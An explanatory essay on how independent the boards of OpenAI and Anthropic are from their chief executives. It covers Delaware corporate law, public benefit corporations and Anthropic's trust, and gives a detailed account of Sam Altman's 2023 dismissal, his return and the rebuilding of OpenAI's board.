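# Board independence from the chief executive at AI companies with nonprofit or mission-driven structures

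## What makes a board independent of the chief executive?

A board is independent of the chief executive to the degree that its directors can judge, overrule and, if necessary, replace that person. This independence has become a public question at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because both have presented their boards as protecting a purpose besides profit. A nonprofit controls OpenAI. Anthropic's charter commits it to a public benefit, and a group of outside trustees elects most of its directors. Both companies also give the chief executive a vote on the board. Sam Altman had a seat on OpenAI's board in mid-2026, and Dario Amodei had one on Anthropic's when the company filed to sell shares to the public that October.

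### Directors, officers and their duties

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a corporation's affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. In a sizable company, the directors leave management to officers such as the chief executive, the president and the head of finance, and direct their work.

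Directors are elected or appointed to the board and vote at its meetings. Officers are employees whom the board can normally dismiss at will, and they can give orders day to day. A single director cannot, because the board acts by majority vote. One person can be both a director and an officer. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are, so each chief executive votes on the board that employs him. The chair, who leads the board's meetings, may come from outside the company or from its management. Bret Taylor, an outsider, chairs both the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, and the company beneath it. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also its president, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

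According to a State of New Hampshire guidebook for charities, a board hires the chief executive, sets their pay, evaluates them and "if necessary, fires" them. The guidebook adds that management does not oversee board members, though in practice the roles sometimes reverse. The Oregon Department of Justice (2017) advises every member of a charity's board to know what the chief executive earns and to take part in the final decision on pay. The power to dismiss the chief executive matters even when nobody is considering it, because a board that could not carry out a dismissal has little leverage when it wants to delay a product or move a budget.

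Directors do all this under a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the benefit of someone else. *The Delaware Way*, an official summary of the State of Delaware's company law, divides this duty into loyalty, which means putting the corporation ahead of one's own gain, and care, which means getting properly informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer widely to directors who meet both standards. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on company officers' reports on matters they reasonably believe are within those officers' competence. A director is therefore much more likely to be held liable for taking a bribe than for believing whatever the chief executive tells her.

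### Who elects the directors, and who corrects them

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, can normally remove them by majority vote with or without cause, and can sue them. In a 2023 account of its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders have these rights, so every mechanism of accountability pushes a board toward their financial interests. This discipline is limited, and dispersed shareholders often don't exercise it. Still, when a board indulges a poor chief executive, the shareholders lose money and have the votes to replace the directors.

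A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out directors who grow too close to the chief executive. Some nonprofits have voting members who take the shareholders' place, but many have none, and their sitting directors choose new directors. Oversight of those boards falls to the state. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If the directors lose their independence, an attorney general has to notice the problem from outside.

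A nonprofit of this kind, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that has run the business since October 2025, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This control comes from a special class of stock rather than the size of the Foundation's stake, which was 26% when the new structure took effect, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI that settled the state's review of the restructuring, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock.

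Those who would usually correct a weak company board have left that job to a nonprofit board, and no outside group elects the nonprofit's directors. The two boards also began with nearly the same members, because at the restructuring every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, joined the company's board. OpenAI said it did this to avoid fragmented governance. That reason has some merit, since two boards that quarrel can leave a company without direction. But the overlap means that the Foundation's directors are mostly reviewing their own work when they review the company board's.

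OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company with stockholders. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves the stockholders financially. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

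Delaware has had such companies since 2013, yet its courts first ruled on their directors' duties only on July 29, 2026. Stockholders of a small private company had sued a committee of its directors over a financing that would lift two investors from roughly 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for stockholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance all three interests even then, and dismissed the case. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a board which acts on good information and without a personal interest should enjoy significant protection. (They practise at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that helped to design Anthropic's trust.)

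That protection covers a board that turns down a profitable product for the public's sake, but also one that goes along with whatever the chief executive proposes, provided it has informed itself and has nothing personal at stake. The Delaware Code gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against the directors. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over the balancing duty. Anthropic also concluded in 2023 that its own legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public.

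Anthropic's remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, casts 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The trustees pick their own successors. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, then, the chief executive is ultimately accountable to a handful of people whom no outside electorate chose, and the board's independence depends heavily on how free those people are from the chief executive's influence.

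### Four meanings of "independent"

Companies, regulators and critics all use the word, and they often mean different things by it.

In the plainest sense, independence is financial. The director has no job at the company and no pay from it beyond a fee for board service, which anyone can check. Anthropic holds its trustees to a strict version of this standard. They own no equity, take no share of profits and receive money only for their time, as Anthropic restated when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Ordinary directors seldom meet that standard, because companies often pay them in stock. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. But a director with a large holding may share the chief executive's desire for fast growth, even if the director owes him nothing.

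A director can also have personal or business ties to the chief executive, such as a marriage, a shared investment, a supply contract, or a long friendship. Lawyers try to cover these ties with general wording. Under the Delaware Code, a relationship is material if it is a "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. The California Attorney General obtained a promise that most directors of OpenAI Group would be neither employees nor managers and would have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides whether a director meets that description. Directors probably know the most about each other's ties, but they may be reluctant to disqualify a colleague they must keep working with.

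Even with full information, it is hard to judge whether a director's ties compromise independence. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, led a research team at OpenAI until 2021. A strict rule might count that job against him, but it quite possibly also gave him the knowledge to challenge the company. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

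Independence also depends on security of tenure, meaning that the chief executive did not give the director the seat and cannot take it away. Formal definitions tend to omit this. The promise to California covers jobs and ties but not who picked the director. Delaware's rule on conflicted transactions goes further: being nominated or elected by a person with an interest in a deal is not, by itself, evidence that a director lacks independence on the deal. The rule is defensible because somebody has to nominate directors, and a court that assumed every nominee was under the nominator's control would find hardly any independent directors at companies with a dominant shareholder. But the rule is about past favours, and a director may care more about what happens next.

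In a hypothetical case, Helen Marsh, a retired hospital administrator, joins the board of an AI company whose chief executive holds most of the votes. She has never worked for the company, takes no pay, owns no shares and had never met the chief executive before he went looking for someone with her background. She passes the financial test, and the company's website rightly lists her as an independent director. In her second year, the safety staff ask for a three-month delay to a new model, but the chief executive wants to release it without the delay. Marsh thinks the staff are right, and two other directors seem to be leaning towards her view.

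Marsh also knows that the holders of a majority of the votes can remove her without giving a reason. If she leads a revolt, the chief executive can replace her and then ask her successor to vote on the same model. She might still vote for the delay, or she might decide, sometimes rightly, that raising her concerns privately is more useful than losing her seat. Her refusal would last only as long as the chief executive tolerated it, even though nobody has bribed her or needs to threaten her.

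The last meaning is independence in practice, a willingness to oppose management when it matters, which no résumé or bylaw can establish. Critics of OpenAI usually mean this kind of independence. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an October 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, described the Foundation's directors as people who largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory, with "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

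Weissman's argument needs some care because an absence of public clashes is consistent with both a strong board and a weak one. Boards argue in private, and a chief executive who expects a refusal may drop a plan before it reaches a vote. The nonprofit's board had also clashed publicly with Altman in November 2023, when it dismissed him, but he returned within days. That board was willing to oppose him but couldn't make its decision last. Still, the critics are right that formal powers prove little until somebody uses them, and outsiders have few other ways to judge whether a board is independent.

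### Why a mission raises the stakes

The board of an ordinary company can judge its chief executive partly by sales, profit and the share price. These depend on customers and investors, most of whom don't work for the chief executive, so even a lazy or friendly board can see the results without asking hard questions. Profit is an imperfect measure of management, but it is roughly what shareholders want.

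The same figures can mislead a board that guards a mission. Under OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California, for example, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If the company releases a model that sells extremely well, the sales show that people wanted it, but not whether the company tested it enough. That may not become clear for years, or may become clear all at once. A chief executive could therefore beat every commercial target while failing to serve the mission, which the nonprofit keeps control to protect.

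A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, the directors set the objectives and choose the standards for measuring progress, and using an outside standard is optional. If the directors are close to the chief executive, or simply adopt what management drafts, management ends up judging its own performance.

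Anthropic has argued that most daily decisions do not set public benefit against commercial success, and that the two often reinforce each other, since safety research depends on having frontier models and frontier models depend on revenue. It expected its trust to matter mainly in extreme events. If that is right, good results are fair evidence about management most of the time, but poor evidence in the extreme events for which the structure exists. A chief executive with a record of commercial success is also hardest to refuse in those events, because investors and employees have done well under him and can make themselves heard. The general public, Anthropic noted in the same account, has no contract through which to charge the company for harm. A director who holds out on the public's behalf is acting for people who cannot re-elect her, so it matters a good deal whether the chief executive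 can remove her.

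## Why did OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman not last?

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023 had much of the protection that Helen Marsh lacked in the hypothetical case. They sat on the board of a nonprofit, had the legal power to remove the chief executive, and could not be voted out by anyone outside the board. Three of the four had no job at OpenAI and, according to the company's announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023), no equity in it. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

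### Six seats and four votes

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd left during the year, for different reasons. Their seats were still empty in November, so the board consisted of three employees and three outsiders.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal | After the settlement |
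|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Had no warning | Chief executive again, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Had no warning | Back at the company, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
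| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research center on technology and security | Voted for it | Left the board |

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a meeting. This takes five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six. Sutskever and the three outside directors had four votes, so the attempt would have failed if any of them had refused.

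Sutskever had been watching the numbers. Lawyers questioned him on October 1, 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his answers. He said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures gave him one. (A judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the case put most of the people involved in the dismissal under oath.)

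The directors were also at risk, because four votes could remove any of them. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point had supported it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together had three votes, one short of the number needed to remove her. Once four directors were against Altman, they had good reason to act before anyone found out, but their haste hurt them later.

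### What the directors held against him

The board said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities, but it gave no example. The details came out over the following years, mostly in testimony.

Toner testified that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). She learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little (courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis, who was still a director when ChatGPT came out, said the entire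 board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. She had also worried about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested.

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) describes two further complaints. Toner said that Altman had not been fully candid about his interests in a startup fund that carried OpenAI's name. The other complaint was that, during the dispute over Toner's paper, Altman had told Sutskever that another director wanted her to resign. That director denied having said this.

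Most of these complaints concern what the directors were or weren't told, which they knew firsthand. For example, they knew that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT. A second group of complaints came from inside management, and the evidence about those is more complicated.

Much of the case against Altman came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. At the trial, jurors watched a recording in which she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also testified that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board.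 Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026) recounts that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati nonetheless called her concerns "completely management related". McCauley described a "culture of lying" among employees who had copied Altman.

Sutskever compiled the complaints from management into a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using email that disappears after it is read. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

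The memo was weaker than its length suggests. In the deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had not talked to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion about the safety board Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. His account of why Altman had left the startup incubator Y Combinator came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap or anyone else. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other people, but he couldn't say whether they did. When a lawyer asked why he had not approached those people himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

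So on many points Murati and Sutskever count as only one witness. Murati has since made the safety board allegation herself under oath, so it now has a direct source, but it is still her word against Altman's.

### Altman's answer

Altman denied having misled anyone at the company. He testified that the dismissal came from "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported that he also doubted that a lack of candor was the whole reason, pointing out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

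Altman's defense is mainly about his intent, which the evidence does little to settle. But a board doesn't need to prove that a chief executive meant to deceive it to lose confidence in him. If directors keep learning important facts from strangers, they can't oversee the company, whether the chief executive hid the facts or never thought to mention them. Altman's objection to the procedure is stronger. Toner acknowledged that the directors voted without hearing from him or Brockman or looking at either man's personnel file.

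Everyone who testified had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever's claim that Altman had lied deserves somewhat more weight than the other testimony because Sutskever had reason to go easy on him. He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and believed that the company was probably paying his legal fees. He still confirmed what he had written about the lying, although he regretted the dismissal.

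### November 16 to 22

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call on Friday, minutes before the public did. In its announcement, the board predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati and said Brockman would give up the chair but keep his job and report to the new chief executive. Brockman quit the same day. Three more people left within hours, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had received no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have contacted him first and that OpenAI in those days was "amateur city", according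 to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

The directors soon met the executives, who told them that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner disagreed and told them, even more directly than this, that letting the company go under could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the mission was for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all subjects, to benefit humanity, and OpenAI could conceivably get in the way of that. Sutskever accepted that the answer might be yes in extreme circumstances, but for him it was "definitely" no that week. Toner's statement probably didn't help the board with people whose work and savings were in the company.

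That weekend the board also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He opposed the merger but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner herself described it only as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

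Meanwhile, some of the directors were bargaining with Altman, though how far they went is in dispute. Altman says that by Saturday morning they wanted him back, and in a text to Murati early on Monday he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The press also reported on Saturday that the board had agreed in principle to resign. Yet on Sunday the directors said in a statement that they stood firmly by their decision. Perhaps they were testing terms that they never agreed on among themselves. In another text, Altman mentioned that D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to accept "a configuration".

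Murati refused to sign Sunday's statement. By then she had told D'Angelo that she was rehiring Altman, and she was working for his return. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. At about 2:30 a.m., Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Directionally very bad."

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter to the board threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

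Shear threatened to resign unless the board that had hired him showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

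### Where the board's power ran out

The board still had a majority against reinstating Altman after Sutskever changed his mind, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the four remaining seats. No court had ordered them to back down, and no shareholder could outvote them. They could have kept refusing indefinitely, but they risked losing the organization they were supposed to govern.

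OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The outside directors owned no shares. This let them judge Altman without considering their own wealth, but it may also have made it easier to underestimate how hundreds of shareholding employees would react. Sutskever, who did own shares, also misjudged the reaction, and told the lawyers that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

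Money was probably not the whole explanation. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when he voted for the dismissal. He also testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. Some employees admired Altman, some feared for their teams, and Toner has since said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Nobody can now separate these motives. Employees signed the petition under their own names, and refusing took some courage once several hundred colleagues had signed, so it is a less reliable guide to their views than a secret ballot would have been.

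A threat to resign carries more weight when employees have somewhere else to work. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI over five years and supplied the computers OpenAI used to train and run its models. Nadella had said in an interview at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He told the jury that "below" meant computing power, "above" meant Microsoft's own products and "around" meant the software interface customers use to reach the models. He said he had wanted to reassure those customers. Zilis took the remark to mean complete control and found it "terrifying".

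Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he wanted to steady OpenAI and, if that failed, to keep its people from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk. That is believable, and Microsoft could accept either outcome. But Nadella was involved in the negotiations. In a text to Murati, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had both told D'Angelo his proposed arrangement "doesn't work". Jurors also saw messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed candidates for the new board. Whatever its purpose, Microsoft's job offer put pressure on the board because it allowed an entire research staff to leave together for an employer that already had the necessary computers. The nonprofit had the votes, but it had no comparable source of money or computing.

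The directors might have kept more people on their side if they had explained themselves. Altman said they gave him little justification beyond the charge that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). Nadella couldn't get specifics from them either, and came away suspecting "jealousies". In their statement on Sunday, they complained of Altman's "lack of transparency" but again gave no example. They probably had sensible reasons for caution, since Murati and Sutskever still worked at the company and detailed accusations might have brought a lawsuit. But they could have told the public, without exposing either of them, that they had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. The story was simple, they knew it first-hand, and most people would have understood why a board should hear about a product before its release.

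The board also had nobody ready to run the company. According to Toner, Murati had told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, since her own complaints had helped cause it. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her position is hard to reconcile with her part in the preparations. Sutskever said he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time", according to Reuters (2026), and she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons". She knew the case against him but was not willing to make it to her staff. Whatever they had agreed with her beforehand, the directors had announced a successor whose public support they couldn't count on.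 Two other technology executives reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it.

### Could the dismissal have held?

Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have disintegrated if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back (凤凰网科技, 2026, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*). On this view, no board could have held out against the staff and Microsoft together. The number of employees who signed the letter and the speed of Microsoft's offer support this view.

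But the directors gave way before the prediction could be tested. Murati had also increased the danger she described, since hers was the first name on the letter. If the chief technology officer and the chief scientist had told the staff on Friday afternoon that the accusations were true, and that they had made many of them themselves, Pachocki and others would still have left, and Microsoft would still have wanted the team. It seems unlikely, though, that nine in ten employees would have signed. With that backing, the board might have kept its decision and lost a large part of the research staff. Toner and Sutskever disagreed about whether the mission could justify such a loss.

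Others hold that the directors got it wrong. The best evidence is how little they checked. They relied on a memo whose author had verified almost nothing, and they never heard Altman's side. A law firm's later review concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding leaves open whether the dismissal was justified, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it isn't obliged to. The directors' own experience of Altman gave them grounds for distrust even without the memo. Their reasons were respectable, but they had not tested them well enough to persuade anyone who started out on Altman's side.

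The explanation that fits most of the testimony is that the directors had a serious case against Altman but hardly any plan for the aftermath. Sutskever had been thinking about the dismissal for a year, yet he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The preparation had gone into collecting evidence against Altman, and very little into preparing for the days after his removal. Secrecy was part of the reason. If the directors had sounded out Microsoft, the senior managers or possible successors, word might have reached Altman, who could have stopped the dismissal by winning over just one of the four directors behind it.

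The need for secrecy explains only part of the board's lack of preparation. The directors could have written a page of examples for the staff of the conduct they objected to, and they could have called Nadella ten minutes before the announcement, when it was too late for Altman to change a vote. They could also have refused to sign anything until Murati agreed to defend the decision in public. If she had said no, they would have found out on Thursday, when Altman was still chief executive and they had time to look for someone else, instead of over the weekend.

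The directors who removed Altman still had some bargaining power at the end because he legally needed their signatures to get his job back. In exchange, D'Angelo kept his board seat, even though Altman had insisted that everyone who supported his removal resign. Altman also returned without a board seat of his own and faced an investigation.

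## How was OpenAI's board rebuilt?

Altman had no board seat for his first three and a half months back as chief executive. The board's three directors had promised to investigate his dismissal, recruit more directors and improve OpenAI's governance. On March 8, 2024, they announced the results and said Altman would rejoin the board.

### How the first three directors got their seats

Bret Taylor chaired the new board, and Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo were its only other members. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had a seat. In letters to the staff in November 2023, Altman and Taylor also announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Microsoft gave up this role in July 2024. According to The Verge's sources, cited by Fortune (2023), the three directors were to assemble a larger board, and both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on it. Taylor (2023) wrote on Twitter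 that he intended to "step away" after the transitional work, but he was still the chair in September 2026.

Altman had proposed this board himself. In a group text on November 21, 2023, he and three Microsoft executives, including Satya Nadella, discussed who might oversee OpenAI. By evening he was suggesting Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as directors, with himself as chief executive but not on the board. GeekWire described the exchange, which came out in full at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

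Altman wasn't choosing freely, though, because the outgoing directors still had to agree. He complained to the Microsoft executives that the arrangement was "bullshit but i want to save this". When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky, Altman replied that he would "accept it" given his conversations with Summers, which sounds like a concession rather than a first choice. He then asked whether the others could live with it. So Summers was a compromise, but he had already talked with the chief executive he would oversee, and Nadella, who ran OpenAI's largest investor, asked if he could call him that night.

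Microsoft had limited influence over the new board. It suggested 13 or 14 people, none of whom got a seat at first, The American Bazaar reported. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. He also acknowledged objecting to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft in AI. Neither joined the board, though Summers did despite Smith's doubts. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March 2024.

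Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". An investor could reasonably want that after that week's events. But a board that guards a mission may sometimes have to put the company at risk, and directors whose main qualification is steadiness may be reluctant to do so.

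### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the investigation that Altman had agreed to. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, they interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, and two senior partners in New York led the work.

It made sense to leave D'Angelo off the committee, since he had voted for the dismissal and was an obvious witness. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in that vote, but they owed their seats to the same settlement that gave Altman his job back. In his letter to the staff, Altman thanked both for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. Their committee would have to recommend whether the board should stand by that settlement.

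WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion", had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management, and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. It attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" between him and the board, and concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal.

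According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. The statement had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, so WilmerHale was confirming that this was the directors' actual reason. The summary does not state whether the accusation was true.

WilmerHale also ruled out several other motives for the dismissal: worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners. The list omits Altman's statements to the directors themselves, which were the subject of their complaint. The finding also does not necessarily conflict with Mira Murati's later testimony that Altman had misreported the lawyers' advice on a safety review, because the directors could have been troubled by a false statement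 about safety without thinking that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI did not publish a full report, as OODAloop (2024) noted at the time, so the public doesn't know which incidents the lawyers examined, whose account they believed when witnesses disagreed, or what had destroyed the directors' trust. A full report may not exist. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker article in April 2026, said that the investigation had not produced a written report. OODAloop had referred to a report that the lawyers submitted, but OpenAI's own summary mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times.

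Companies often have good reasons to keep a law firm's findings private, because publication can expose witnesses and help people who are suing the company. These reasons are much weaker against putting the findings in writing for the board's own use. If WilmerHale reported only orally, directors who joined later cannot read what it concluded about the chief executive they oversee. They would have to ask those who heard the briefings, and of the two committee members, only Taylor is still on the board.

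### Altman's return to the board

"We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said when the review ended. D'Angelo was one of the three directors at the time, so he apparently now supported Altman, whom he had voted to dismiss. The special committee also recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman.

OpenAI announced that Altman "as CEO, will rejoin" the board, and gave no further argument for it. The review gave the directors at least some basis for deciding that Altman should run the company. But they also had to decide whether he should vote on the board that supervises him, and the published findings contain nothing relevant to that. Brockman's case shows that these are separate questions. Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and both men, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI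 has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The new board expressed full confidence in both, but the announcement gave only Altman a seat.

Three outsiders joined the board with Sam Altman: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. All had run or advised large organizations, but none had made a career in AI safety.

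The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It added committees, including one for mission and strategy. The hotline addressed a weakness of the old board, which had depended on a few senior executives for information and had gone to great lengths to hide those conversations.

The conflict policy is harder to judge from outside. In May 2026, the US House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about his personal investments. Citing The Wall Street Journal, its chairman, James Comer, noted that the new board had created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, but that OpenAI had not disclosed any of the details. Comer asked for a briefing and every conflict policy since 2015.

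The letter also cited reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, the nuclear energy company that had worried Shivon Zilis when she was a director. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021. The proposed deal would have valued it at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. An audit committee may have handled this properly, for instance by keeping Altman out of the decision, but OpenAI hadn't said so publicly when Comer wrote, and some of its staff evidently weren't reassured.

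### Did his absence from the board change anything?

While Altman was off the board, its three members commissioned and received an investigation of him, chose three new directors and prepared the new policies. His absence probably mattered most for the investigation, because few people would have called it independent if he had been voting on the board that received the results. But the directors could have got much of the same benefit by having him withdraw from everything concerning the review.

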